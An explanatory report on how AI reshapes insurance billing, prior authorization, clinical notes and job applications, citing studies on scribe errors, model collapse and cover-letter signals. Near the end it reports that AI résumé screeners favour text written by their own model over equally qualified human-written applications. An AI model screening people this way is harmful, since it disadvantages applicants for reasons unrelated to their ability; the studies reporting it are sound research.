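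A doctor with at least five downcoded claims can ask Cigna for an exemption. Cigna then reads the notes for a sample of the claims it reduced and grants the exemption if the doctor had billed at least 80 percent of them at the right level. If Cigna has reduced 100 claims, and the doctor had billed 75 correctly and 25 one level too high, the reductions fix the 25 and make the other 75 wrong, yet the doctor doesn't qualify. Lowering every flagged claim by one level makes the levels more accurate only if more than half of the claims were too high.

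Appeals could restore some of the reduced visits to their original level. But a reduction typically costs a practice only $15 to $75 per visit, and many practices don't appeal because the paperwork would cost more, according to Hardy (2026), in *Are payors downcoding your evaluation and management services?*. A doctor close to Cigna's limit may find it easier to bill fewer high-level visits, even if that means underbilling some that deserve the level. If AI scribes raise every doctor's levels together, comparing doctors with their peers won't reveal the change.

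Regulators have since restricted the policy. In California, Cigna held it back from health maintenance organization plans in October 2025 and paused it in November for other plans in which Cigna bears the insurance risk, but still offered it to employers that pay their own workers' claims (BenefitsPRO, 2025). In March 2026, Maryland fined Cigna $80,000 and ordered it to stop reducing codes automatically. Cigna reprocessed the affected Maryland claims back to October 1 and said it would continue limited reviews within state law, according to Hille and Bazos (2026) in *Maryland orders Cigna to halt underpaying doctors or give cause*. In July, the governor of Illinois signed a broader ban on automatic downcoding, which applies to insurance companies generally, according to Miletich in *Pritzker signs downcoding transparency bill into law*.

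### The insurers' case

Insurers have good reasons to check claims. Hospitals and doctors have coded more heavily for decades, and without checks a false code carries no risk. Billing at a higher level can also raise what patients pay, because many owe a percentage of the bill. Cigna argues that its R49 policy protects patients from "improper bills" without refusing more claims or delaying care. A California bill would require insurers to review clinical information before downcoding, and the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' analysis of it, *AB 2431* (2026), also acknowledges growing evidence of upcoding.

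However, reading every note can cost an insurer more than it saves. If a review costs $30 and each overstated visit costs the insurer $40, reading the note for every claim saves money only if more than three-quarters of the claims are overstated. The small sums involved therefore discourage insurers from reading notes, just as they discourage doctors from appealing.

Auditing a sample avoids this problem. Reading 20 notes from one doctor under suspicion would cost $600, and if they showed a pattern of errors, Maryland's rules would let the insurer require records with that doctor's later claims. State investigators also examined Maryland's four other largest health insurers and did not find them downcoding, so insurers can operate there without the practice.

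Asking providers about suspicious codes may also work. In Becker's *Where payers stand in the ‘AI arms race’ with providers*, the co-founder of Angle Health, a small insurer, says that staff review every claim its AI flags and that providers usually fix coding problems when prompted. This is one company's account of itself, but it suggests that review can correct errors without assuming fraud.

Prior authorization also saves money: the Peterson Health Technology Institute cites estimates that it reduces medical and drug spending by as much as 5 percent. The saving could come from avoiding useless care, refusing useful care, or both, and some reviewers profit either way. *Inside the Company Helping America's Biggest Health Insurers Deny Coverage for Treatments* (Miller, Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that EviCore, which handles authorizations for insurers, promises them $3 in savings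 for every $1 they spend on its services.

Insurers can skip the notes without advanced AI. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) quotes a former Cigna doctor who described rejecting claims without opening patients' files: "We literally click and submit."

### One request for an arthritis drug

Suppose a woman with rheumatoid arthritis has taken methotrexate for 18 months and hydroxychloroquine for six, and her joints are still swollen. Her doctor wants to prescribe a biologic, an expensive drug that suppresses the immune system. Her insurer covers biologics only after two conventional drugs have failed, a requirement called step therapy.

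The doctor's AI drafts a letter from the patient's chart with the diagnosis, the two drugs already tried and their doses, and an argument for the new drug. It omits the billing code and the length of treatment. The insurer's software flags the omissions, and a reviewer refuses the request as incomplete. The doctor's AI reads the refusal and drafts an appeal that adds the code, asks for 12 months of treatment, and points out that two conventional drugs have failed. A second reviewer approves the request. The patient's record now contains a refusal and a reversal, although her illness and the medical evidence have not changed.

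The omissions are realistic. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, Awan and Raza (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write a letter for each of 45 invented cases. Physicians had checked that the cases, which covered five specialties, were realistic. The letters' average scores for clinical content and structure ranged from 11.69 to 11.98 out of 12. But only 45 of the 135 letters included billing codes, and only 12 asked for a specific length of treatment.

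Awan and Raza never sent the letters to an insurer, so the scores don't show how many would have won approval. They found no invented clinical facts, but they had given the models complete histories and checked only five letters in detail by hand. When they audited their automated scoring, they looked only for scores that were too low. All three models are well behind today's best. The missing codes should be easy to supply, since a hospital's billing system already has them.

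More importantly, most letters addressed the insurers' criteria, even though Awan and Raza had withheld these from the models. Claude addressed them fully in 15 of the 16 step-therapy cases, Gemini in 14 and GPT-4o in 8. The models had apparently learned from public text what insurers look for. All three lost points on the same four cases, where the criteria were new, varied between insurers, or left much to the insurer's discretion.

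### The cost of another round

The Peterson Health Technology Institute cites an estimate that each round of an authorization request costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30. If the arthritis appeal costs as much as the original request, the two rounds cost the insurer and provider a combined $120 to $160. AI that halved the cost of a round would still raise total spending if it more than doubled the number of rounds.

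Participants in the institute's January 2026 workshop thought something like this was happening. Several described "bot wars", in which automated exchanges multiply the messages about each request, and one provider complained of a growing review queue. The contest model predicts this when activity takes less effort, but these are participants' impressions, not measurements. The institute found no evidence yet that AI lowers the average cost per claim once the price of the AI is included. Only 40 percent of authorization transactions are automated, so further automation could bring both savings and many more messages.

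### What a reversal shows

Published refusal rates are hard to compare because their denominators differ. The Peterson institute reports that insurers initially refuse about one in 10 authorization requests. Becker's instead gives claim figures from the Cleveland Clinic, a large hospital system.

| Requests or claims | Share refused at first | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization requests, insurers generally | About 10% | No overall figure |
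| Authorization requests, Medicare Advantage, 2022 | About 7% | In later figures, patients and providers appealed 12% of refusals and won 82% of those appeals |
| Authorization requests to EviCore, Arkansas, since 2021 | Almost 20%, in full or in part | No figure |
| Claims from the Cleveland Clinic | More than 15% | Less than 2% still refused after appeals |

For every 1,000 Medicare Advantage refusals, the appeal figures imply about 120 appeals, of which 98 end in reversal. The insurer upholds the other 22 refusals, and nobody challenges the remaining 880. If every reversal corrects a mistake and every upheld refusal is right, the number of mistaken refusals could be anywhere from 98 to 978, depending on how many of the unchallenged ones were mistaken. If some reversals don't correct mistakes, the minimum is lower.

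A refusal may be overturned because the insurer misjudged the original request, because the appeal supplied evidence that the request lacked, or because the provider persisted until another reviewer agreed or the insurer decided the dispute wasn't worth its cost. The Cleveland Clinic eventually gets at least 86 percent of its refused claims paid, while Medicare Advantage patients and providers overturn only about 10 percent of authorization refusals. Claims and authorizations are different, but much of that gap could come from how many refusals each group chooses to fight.

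To separate these explanations, researchers would need the file as it stood at the refusal and at the reversal. If the medical evidence was the same both times, the first decision was probably wrong or the case was close. One pilot suggests that many appeals stem from incomplete requests. Optum, a health services company, reported that automatically checking requests at the Cleveland Clinic cut refusals for missing information by 68 percent and appeals by 88 percent. Optum was evaluating its own product, and the pilot covered only drug authorizations.

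### How insurers' entries become other people's data

When Cigna lowers a visit from level 4 to level 3, it works out the new level from the claim and the doctor's billing history, so a reader who already has both learns nothing new about the patient from the change. Someone who sees only the paid level can't tell a reduced level 4 from a true level 3.

Even the practice may not notice the reduction. Cigna marks it on the explanation sent with the payment, according to *CMS NCD Updates and Coding Revisions*, a notice from the American College of Radiology. But Hardy warns that some other insurers record reductions as ordinary contract adjustments. A practice that uses those payments as a benchmark may then underestimate how complex its visits were.

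Mello and colleagues warn that refusals can also mislead software that insurers train on them. After the appeals in the Medicare Advantage example, 902 of the 1,000 refusals still stand. If a quarter of the 880 unchallenged ones were wrong, an insurer that trained its software on final decisions would be using 220 mistakes as examples of correct refusals. Hospitals can train their software on the same decisions to learn which wording succeeds. Federal rules require many insurers to offer electronic authorization by January 2027, which should make such data easier to collect. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* warns that companies might use shared data to train AI in ways that current agreements don't allow.

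Insurers also shape future notes by publishing their criteria. Cigna's *Evaluation and Management Services* (2025) prohibits "cloned" notes, which include notes worded similarly to earlier entries for the same patient. The rule addresses the risk that doctors copy old text without checking that it is still true. But a patient whose diabetes hasn't changed should have similar notes from one visit to the next. A scribe that rephrases the same facts each time would satisfy the rule but make it harder for the next doctor to see that nothing has changed.

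Criteria also differ between insurers. In a study cited by the Peterson Health Technology Institute, four large insurers together required authorization for more than 5,000 procedure codes, but all four required it for only 3 percent of those codes. Software that tailors letters to each insurer could therefore describe identical patients differently. In Medicare Advantage, insurers also add their own diagnoses to the record, so a later reader may have to allow for the incentives of both providers and insurers.

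### Have insurers erased the early gains?

In December 2025, Dai and colleagues predicted that providers' extra revenue from AI scribes would be temporary. They expected insurers to respond with audits, downcoding and lower base rates, and Medicare to reduce risk scores further. Providers that adopted scribes late could miss the early gains and still face the lower rates.

Suppose 100 equal practices bill the same insurer, and 80 of them buy a scribe that raises their billing by 5 percent. Total billing rises by 4 percent, so the insurer cuts all its rates by about 3.8 percent to bring spending back to its original level. The practices with scribes end up about 1 percent ahead, before paying for the software, and the other 20 lose 3.8 percent. If those 20 then buy scribes and the insurer cuts rates again, every practice returns to its original revenue, and the late buyers will never have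 gained.

The prediction about late adopters depends on insurers cutting rates for everyone. If the insurer reduces only the claims of practices whose billing has risen, the 20 practices without scribes lose nothing. Dai and colleagues cite Cigna's R49 policy as an example of how insurers will respond and say it reduces "many" high-level claims, but Cigna says it affects only about 1 percent of the physicians in its network. The policy would not affect a doctor who bills like most others, whether or not that doctor uses a scribe.

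Events in 2026 support the prediction that insurers would respond. By April, according to the Peterson Health Technology Institute, insurers were using algorithms to reduce unusual high-level claims, comparing doctors with peers who had similar patients, and paying less for some billing modifiers. But several insurers had paused, delayed or withdrawn their policies after opposition from doctors and regulators, and legislators in Missouri and Indiana had introduced bills to restrict AI-enabled downcoding. Dai and colleagues had not forecast resistance on this scale.

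Medicare's new fees look more like the across-the-board cut in the forecast. *Medicare's final 2027 fee schedule cuts pay* (Littrell, 2026) reports that, from January 2027, Medicare will pay 2.31 percent less per relative value unit and 20 percent less for same-day visits. These cuts will affect practices with and without scribes. However, Medicare also cut its rate per unit several times before scribes were common, so the timing of the new rate cut doesn't show that AI coding caused it.

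The Peterson institute shares the concern about late adopters, and points to federal data suggesting that late adopters are more often small, rural or independent. Those data cover hospitals' use of predictive AI, so they are only a rough guide to which doctors lack scribes. No published figures yet compare the revenue of early and late adopters before and after an insurer's response. Insurers have begun to push back, but no evidence so far shows that they have erased the early gains or left late adopters worse off.

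## What happens when AI reads records that AI wrote?

Software that drafts an appeal or reviews a claim often works from notes that other software wrote. A record can lose information this way even if nobody is trying to raise or cut a payment. *A prebill control plane for record integrity* (Smith and Judeh, 2026) describes an invented patient, a 34-year-old woman on oral contraceptives who develops a blood clot in her lung after a long flight and needs oxygen. An AI summary reduces this to a clot and a blood thinner. The summary is true, but the next doctor can't learn from it what may have caused the clot or how ill she was. Omitting the signs of severity could even cost the hospital money.

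Mistakes without a financial motive should affect diagnoses that pay nothing about as often as those that pay, while gaming should affect the paying ones more often. The difference shrinks if a hospital corrects only the mistakes that cost it money.

### An experiment on 300 hospital stays

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, used the records of 300 stays from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care patients. The database predates AI-written notes, so the researchers had added any AI text in the records themselves. Seven AI models read each patient's notes in order and wrote the part of the discharge summary that recounts the stay. The researchers compared each model's account with the one the patient's own doctor had written.

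In the first test, the researchers told another model to summarize the notes so far and add nothing new, then inserted its summaries between the later notes. Because longer records might be harder to summarize whatever they contain, the researchers also made versions with the same amount of text in the same places, either copied from earlier notes or taken from standard templates. The inserted text made up 5 to 50 percent of the record.

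Inserting AI summaries into the record made later summaries worse for all seven AI readers, while copied and template text made little difference. When inserted text made up a quarter of the record, the readers' summaries scored 0.66 to 1.13 points lower (out of 100) on word overlap with the doctor's summary with AI summaries than with copied notes. When it made up half, the main reader's accuracy rating was 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale with AI summaries than with copied snippets. Liu and colleagues call the effect modest. It is about half the normal variation between two runs on the same record, so nobody would notice it in a single summary.

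To test whether AI wording was the problem, they had the model reword the copied notes without changing their content. The table shows the change in the main reader's word overlap, in points.

| Inserted share of the record | Reworded notes compared with copied notes | AI summaries compared with reworded notes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.07 | −0.28 |
| 25% | −0.07 | −0.59 |
| 50% | 0.00 | −0.92 |

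Rewording had no detectable effect, so the damage came from what the AI summaries contained. The model that wrote the summaries was one of the seven readers, and it lost about as much as the main reader did.

The extra material seems to have been mostly clutter. When AI-written notes made up a quarter of the record, the main reader's summaries contained about four more claims than with copied notes. The share of claims that the doctor's summary supported was 3.7 percentage points lower, but the share that contradicted it barely changed. Many of the extra claims may have been true but not important enough for the doctor to include.

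The original notes stayed in the record, so a perfect reader could have ignored the summaries and lost no information. The records were therefore as good as before when measured by mutual information, but real readers learned less from them.

### A diagnosis that nobody made

Doctors sometimes mention an illness only to dismiss it. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a patient keeps asking whether a cancer has returned, so the doctor writes that a recurrence is unlikely. An AI model that reads the note may conclude that the doctor is seriously considering a recurrence.

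The second test imitated this kind of mistake. A model wrote two versions of each record. Both reworded the same passage, but one also mentioned, as an open possibility, a diagnosis found nowhere in the original record. The readers summarized both versions. Liu and colleagues counted the added diagnosis as carried forward if it appeared in the summary of the version that mentioned it but not in the other summary.

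The main reader carried forward 24.6 percent of the diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main illness and 16.1 percent of those that rarely do, a difference that was not statistically significant. Across five other readers, the rates ranged from 5.8 to 31.2 percent for the first group and from 2.5 to 23.9 percent for the second.

The diagnoses nearly always remained "possible" in the summaries, and one was changed to a confirmed illness in at most 0.6 percent of cases. But hospitals code an inpatient's uncertain diagnoses as if they were confirmed, so a "possible" illness that is still in the discharge summary could become a false code even if no one overstated it.

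Standard quality scores did not reveal the problem. Liu and colleagues made 70 comparisons of scores with and without the inserted diagnosis, and only two showed a difference, fewer than the three or four expected by chance.

The readers were arguably doing their job, since their instructions were to keep any uncertainty the notes expressed, and nothing in the record marked the new diagnosis as false. The two readers with the best accuracy ratings carried forward the most diagnoses, and the one with the worst rating carried forward the fewest. A more faithful reader could well be more likely to repeat a plausible error, though six readers are too few to establish a pattern.

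The rates also depended on how the insertion was written. When a different model wrote the insertions, the main reader carried forward only 10.2 percent of related diagnoses and 8.3 percent of unrelated ones. That model typically added five or six words, while the first model added 16, and insertions of similar length were carried forward at similar rates.

A doctor on the research team then reviewed 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which came from the altered record. The doctor agreed with the automated scoring on 22 pairs, but judged only 14 of the 24 insertions to be genuine errors. Most of the others were plausible given the record. The researchers had checked that each diagnosis was absent by searching for its official name and some synonyms, which could miss an abbreviated diagnosis.

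Seven of the 14 genuine errors reappeared in the summaries, and the doctor thought five of those seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The researchers chose half of the pairs from cases where the diagnosis carried forward, so seven out of 14 is not an estimate of how often errors spread.

About 95 percent of the insertions used the diagnosis's official title word for word, which doctors seldom do. For the readers, the researchers used models they could run on their own computers, not the strongest available. The experiment shows that AI readers can pass on an unsupported diagnosis, but for these reasons its rates may not apply to a working hospital.

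It also covered only one round of reading. Hospitals keep the old notes, so each new summary is another chance to repeat an error. If five summaries each had an independent 25 percent chance of repeating it, there would be a 76 percent chance that at least one did. If each summary instead replaced the notes behind it, an error with the same chance of surviving each round would survive two rounds only about 6 percent of the time. The 76 percent figure would be lower if the chances weren't independent, and they probably aren't, since a model that skips a passage once may well skip it again. But each repetition also gives the next reader another place to find the error.

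### People were already copying notes

Doctors and nurses repeated text in medical records long before they had AI. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) found that 50.1 percent of the words in 104 million notes duplicated earlier notes. About half of the duplication came from the writer's own notes and half from someone else's. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* reports that notes at one academic medical center grew 60 percent longer between 2009 and 2018.

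Copying also spreads errors. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, studied an intensive care unit where the copied share of trainee doctors' notes rose from 42 percent in 2017 to 56 percent in 2022. The share they typed or dictated fell from 18 to 9 percent. A reviewer checked the copied text in 173 notes against orders, scans and medication records, and found 521 errors in 149 of them. One note included a line copied from two days earlier stating that there was no new imaging, although the patient had had two scans in the past day.

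That error count is high partly because 61 percent of the errors were omissions, such as a plan that left out a current antibiotic. Grattan and colleagues did not check the typed text, so they don't know whether it was more accurate. Notes with more copied text had more outdated statements, but not more errors of other kinds.

Exact copies are easier to find than AI summaries because software can match the words. If AI rewords a doubtful diagnosis in three later notes, the notes can look like three separate opinions. Smith and Judeh expect AI to spread errors faster and make them harder to trace, but they say the clinical importance of this is uncertain.

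AI scribes have so far had a small effect on the length of clinical notes. In *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians*, progress notes grew by about 5 percent after clinicians started using a scribe, while the time spent writing notes for each visit fell from 6.2 to 5.3 minutes. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a study in which emergency notes became shorter, perhaps because the scribe was more concise or because it left things out.

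### How often scribes get the visit wrong

Errors in AI-drafted notes can carry forward if they enter the record. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), doctors at the University of California, Davis checked 356 AI scribe drafts from their own visits in the summer of 2024. Of these drafts, 18 percent left out something the doctor would have included, 11.5 percent contained something invented, and 9.3 percent wrongly included or misattributed something from the conversation. The errors included a statement that a patient had diabetes and, in another draft, a history of osteoporosis with no evidence for it.

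About two-thirds of the drafts raised no concerns, and 5.3 percent contained an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. In a separate sample of 960 notes, doctors left 14.9 percent unedited. If they did so regardless of accuracy, about eight notes in every 1,000 would enter the record unedited with a serious error. The real figure could be lower, since doctors may be more likely to leave a draft unedited when it is correct. But this estimate excludes any serious errors that doctors miss in the drafts they do edit.

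Simulated visits can be used to compare different scribes on the same conversation. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how the province tested 20 scribes on two recordings before approving them all. In at least one recording, nine scribes invented content, 12 recorded the wrong drug, and 17 missed important details about mental health. One invented finding was that the doctor had found no masses. These figures count scribes, so they are not error rates per note. Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objects that better systems have appeared since the test.

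Studies comparing AI-written medical notes with clinicians' notes have had mixed results. Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five simulated visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who had written them. The clinicians' notes scored higher for every visit, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The gap was widest for a patient with back pain, for whom the clinicians' notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3 (HealthDay, 2026). *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from real appointments, and there the AI notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' 34.6, although the clinicians' notes scored slightly higher on accuracy.

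Clinicians may take more care when writing notes for a study than when they have a full waiting room, which could explain the disagreement. If so, the result from real appointments is the better guide to the notes a scribe replaces, though it rests on only 18 pairs.

### When models train on their own output

All of these errors can affect a reader the next time it opens the patient's record, but correcting the notes removes them. Model collapse, in which models get worse because they were trained on text that earlier models produced, can distort what a model writes even about patients whose own records contain no AI text, and correcting one patient's notes doesn't repair the model.

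Rare conditions are the most likely to disappear. Suppose a condition appears in one of every 1,000 notes, and each new model learns from 1,000 notes that the previous one wrote. Even if every model exactly reproduced the frequencies it had learned, the first batch would have a 37 percent chance of containing no case of the condition. The chance that it has vanished rises to about 69 percent by the fourth batch, and a model trained only on later batches can't recover it. Larger batches make this loss less likely, but real models also tend to favor common phrases over rare ones. Keeping the original notes in the training data prevents the condition from vanishing.

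He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested this with medical data. They trained a model on 216,307 chest X-ray reports, had it write new ones, and trained a fresh copy of the starting model on those alone. After four generations, the vocabulary had fallen from 12,078 words to about 200, and masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sampled reports. With eye clinic notes, the vocabulary grew because irrelevant words appeared, so counting distinct words would have suggested an improvement.

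In another experiment, each generation of models saw real X-rays but learned from the previous generation's reports. The rate of false reassurance, where a report lists no acute findings despite a serious abnormality, rose from 13.3 to 40.3 percent. The exact figures may be unreliable, because He and colleagues report in one place that detection of collapsed lungs fell from 82 to 30 percent and in another that the models came to report a collapsed lung in 95 percent of images.

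In *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) repeatedly trained two small models to answer questions about medical research, either on the previous generation's answers or, as a control, on the original human ones. The larger model's score for naming the same diseases as the human answer fell by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it trained on AI answers, and rose by 0.01 when it trained on human ones. Its answers also grew from 42 to 60 words with AI training data, but shrank slightly with human data. Repeated training alone therefore doesn't explain the decline. Bhandari and Lingthep tested only two model sizes and don't claim that collapse is universal.

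Both experiments replaced all of the human text, which a hospital has little reason to do. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable with synthetic data alone and reports that keeping real data in each round reduces it. He and colleagues also tried mixtures of human and AI reports, and measured how badly the fourth generation predicted real reports (lower is better). The score was 211.5 with no human reports, 8.2 when they made up a quarter of the training data, and 6.2 when they made up three-quarters, compared with about 5 at the start. By this measure, most of the improvement came from the first quarter. But the model trained on one-quarter human reports still used only 43 different words in the reports it wrote, even though it predicted real ones well. Adding more AI reports without human ones made the predictions worse.

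Checking the AI text can also help. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which models trained on a checked selection of AI text did better than those trained on unchecked text, and sometimes better than those trained on the full human set. Doctors who correct scribe drafts could provide such a check, though the unedited notes at Davis suggest it would be uneven. Neither He and colleagues nor Bhandari and Lingthep trained a model on the mixture of typed, copied, AI-drafted and corrected notes that hospitals now hold, so their results don't show whether, or how quickly, models trained on these notes would collapse.

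## Have AI-written messages lost their value in other markets?

Medical researchers can rarely trace an entry from its writer to the reader's decision and then check whether the entry was true. This is easier in online freelance markets, because the platform stores each application, the employer's choice and the result of the job.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 small coding jobs posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. Each applicant named a price and wrote a short letter. Employers had to choose quickly from a crowd. Galdin describes them receiving about 60 applications within a few minutes, in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*

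### Why effort carried information

An employer can learn from an applicant's letter even if it only restates the job and contains nothing to check. As an invented example, suppose half of all applicants are able, and a letter tailored to the job raises an applicant's expected earnings by $2. An able worker understands the job quickly and can write the letter in time worth $1, while a weaker worker needs time worth $3. Only able workers gain by writing the letter, so the employer can use it to identify them, which gives one full bit of information about each applicant.

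If AI cuts the cost of a tailored letter to five cents for everyone, all the applicants send one and the employer learns nothing from it. This happens even if every statement in the letters is true. Asking for longer letters wouldn't help, because AI can write those just as cheaply. The reasoning comes from the economist Michael Spence, who argued in 1973 that an action can reveal ability if it is easier for able people than for others.

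### Letters before and after ChatGPT

To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade each letter from 0 to 2 on nine questions. Five were about the particular job, such as whether the worker had read the post and understood how complex the task was. The other four covered relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. The job-specific questions counted double, but a letter scored zero on them if it nearly duplicated another letter from the same worker. Galdin and Silbert measured effort as the time between opening the job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

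| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (out of 18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Price cut that helped an applicant as much as a score one standard deviation higher | $26 | $15 |
| Extra chance of a five-star result, per three points of score | 5 percentage points | None detectable |
| Extra chance of a five-star result, per doubling of effort | 3.5 percentage points | 3.2 percentage points |

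The last two rows follow from the published estimates. They cover only hired workers, and there were far fewer in the later period (1,659, compared with 8,185). Even so, the margin of error for 2024 is narrow enough to rule out a link between scores and results as strong as the earlier one.

The letters' scores varied more than before, but employers could no longer use the differences to predict who would do the job well. Before ChatGPT, a worker who spent longer on an application usually produced a higher-scoring letter, but among letters written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower. Effort still predicted good work in 2024, but employers can't observe effort directly and could no longer infer it from the letter.

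This makes it less likely that letters stopped predicting results because AI helped all freelancers finish coding jobs equally well. In that case, effort should have stopped predicting results too.

### How employers responded to the writing tool

The platform launched its AI tool in April 2023 for workers on its more expensive membership plans. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, followed 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs in the months around the launch. They measured tailoring by how closely a letter's distinctive words matched those in the job post. Access to the tool increased tailoring most among workers who had tailored their letters least, so letters differed less on this measure.

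After the launch, the link between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer weakened by 52 percent overall, by 70 percent for letters written with the tool and by 36 percent for the rest. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, so workers who wrote their own letters probably lost some of the benefit too. But some workers who didn't use the tool may have used ChatGPT, so the 36 percent isn't a clean measure of the harm to people who wrote without AI.

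Employers who had recently hired on the platform discounted tailoring more than those who had not. Employers also gave 22 percent more weight to a worker's reputation score when deciding whom to contact. The score reflects past jobs and reviews, so this change favors established workers over newcomers.

The messages may still have carried some sign of effort. Workers submitted more than three-quarters of the AI drafts within a minute, but a given worker was more likely to get a job when they spent longer on the draft. Workers may have spent longer on jobs that suited them better, so the editing itself may not have improved their chances.

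### The simulated effect on hiring

Galdin and Silbert modeled the market before ChatGPT, inferring each worker's ability from the price and effort the worker chose. They then simulated the same market with no information in the letters to estimate the effect on hiring. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often.

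In the model of the original market, letter scores had a correlation of 0.55 with ability. If both are normally distributed, a letter gave the employer 0.26 bits of information about ability. Employers had little other information about it, since the worker's reputation, country and how quickly they found the job explained only about 3 percent of the variation in ability, or 0.02 bits. Able workers also tended to have higher costs, which hurt them once employers chose mainly on price. The average winning bid fell by 5 percent, roughly enough to compensate employers for hiring less able workers.

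Nobody has observed this shift toward less able workers. The simulation assumes that letters become worthless, whereas employers in 2024 still put some value on better letters. It also leaves out every other effect of AI on the market, and the accuracy of its measure of ability depends on the accuracy of the theory behind it.

The observed changes were smaller or harder to interpret. After ChatGPT's release, employers filled jobs at 97 percent of the earlier rate, and the completion rate was 99 percent of its earlier level. Cui and colleagues also found no clear change in hiring, completion or prices in the months after the tool's launch. But completion is a crude measure of quality, and AI help with the coding could have made up for weaker hires. The average winning bid fell by 4.6 percent, close to the simulated figure, but the average of all bids fell by 4.4 percent, so the drop doesn't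 show that employers had begun to choose cheaper applicants.

### Start-up pitches with and without ChatGPT

Start-up investors also have to judge people by what they write. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, tested how well employers and investors could recognize expertise. In 2023 they had 343 people write cover letters or start-up pitches, both in a field they had worked in and in one they had not. Each person wrote a first draft without ChatGPT and could then use it to revise. The researchers asked 801 people with experience in hiring or investing to estimate how likely each writer was to have worked in the field.

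When writers could use ChatGPT, readers' errors grew by 4 to 9 percent, and readers became 6 to 9 percent more interested in costlier evidence, such as a background check on an applicant or a market study of a business idea. The messages lost a modest amount of value, and the reduced effort of writing them explains only part of the loss. The instructions told writers to sound like experts even in a field they didn't know, so some of the loss may have come from writers bluffing better.

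The result was the opposite for writers from non-English-speaking countries. ChatGPT helped the experts among them more than the non-experts, and readers became better at telling the two apart. In the researchers' model, AI can make a pitch more informative than it was before AI. If expertise and random noise each have a variance of 1, a pitch explains half of the variation in expertise. If AI adds a boost with a variance of 0.5 that is unrelated to expertise, the share falls to 40 percent. If experts instead get larger boosts, with a covariance of 0.3 between boost and expertise, the share rises to 55 percent.

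Readers may also respond differently if they can recognize human writing. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that AI improved weaker applicants' cover letters the most but didn't win them more interviews, because it improved standard passages that mattered little to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people.

### When the screener is also AI

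Many employers now use AI to read applications, and it can favor writing in its own style. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had language models write their own versions of 2,245 human-written résumés and then choose between versions. Most models chose their own version far more often than the human one, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the screener were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people with human-written résumés. Telling the screener to ignore a résumé's origin, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the bias by 17 to 63 percent.

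That advantage comes from competing against people who don't use AI. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) examines a market in which everyone uses it. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 500 candidates, and nine of them also acted as screeners. The screeners tended to favor the same writing models, and all of them marked down letters from two small models that applicants could run free on a laptop. But when the screeners also saw the candidates' CVs, the largest average advantage of any writing model shrank by almost three-quarters. In the worst pairing of models, about 8% of strong candidates lost their place to a weaker one because of the model that wrote their letter.

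An applicant's choice of model therefore works like unequal gaming ability, because it adds differences between applications that have nothing to do with the applicants. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reports a similar weakness. Screeners' decisions changed with a résumé's presentation even though the evidence of competence stayed the same. These studies test consistency. Pagan and colleagues, for instance, defined a strong candidate as one whose CV closely matched the wording of the job description, so their results don't show whether AI screeners choose people who do the job well.

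Applicants have begun to adapt to AI screeners, though the evidence comes from news reports that can't establish how common this is. *Job applicants know AI is reading their CV* (Cawley, 2026) describes applicants rewriting their CVs to get past the software. *Neither side thinks hiring is working* (Cawley, 2026), published earlier the same month, describes young job seekers rewriting theirs because they feared sounding like AI. An applicant who doesn't know whether a person or a program will read the CV may feel both pressures.

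### Which lessons apply to medical records

Cover letters' loss of value is a poor guide to what will happen to diagnosis codes. A tailored letter was informative largely because it took effort, so AI could destroy its value by removing that effort. A diagnosis code refers to a fact about the patient, which a laboratory result can sometimes confirm, so a correct code is informative however little effort it took. Galdin and Silbert draw a similar distinction, arguing that AI can harm communication when writers want to persuade and improve it when they want to inform. A hospital often uses the same code to do both, persuading the insurer to pay and telling the patient's next doctor what was wrong.

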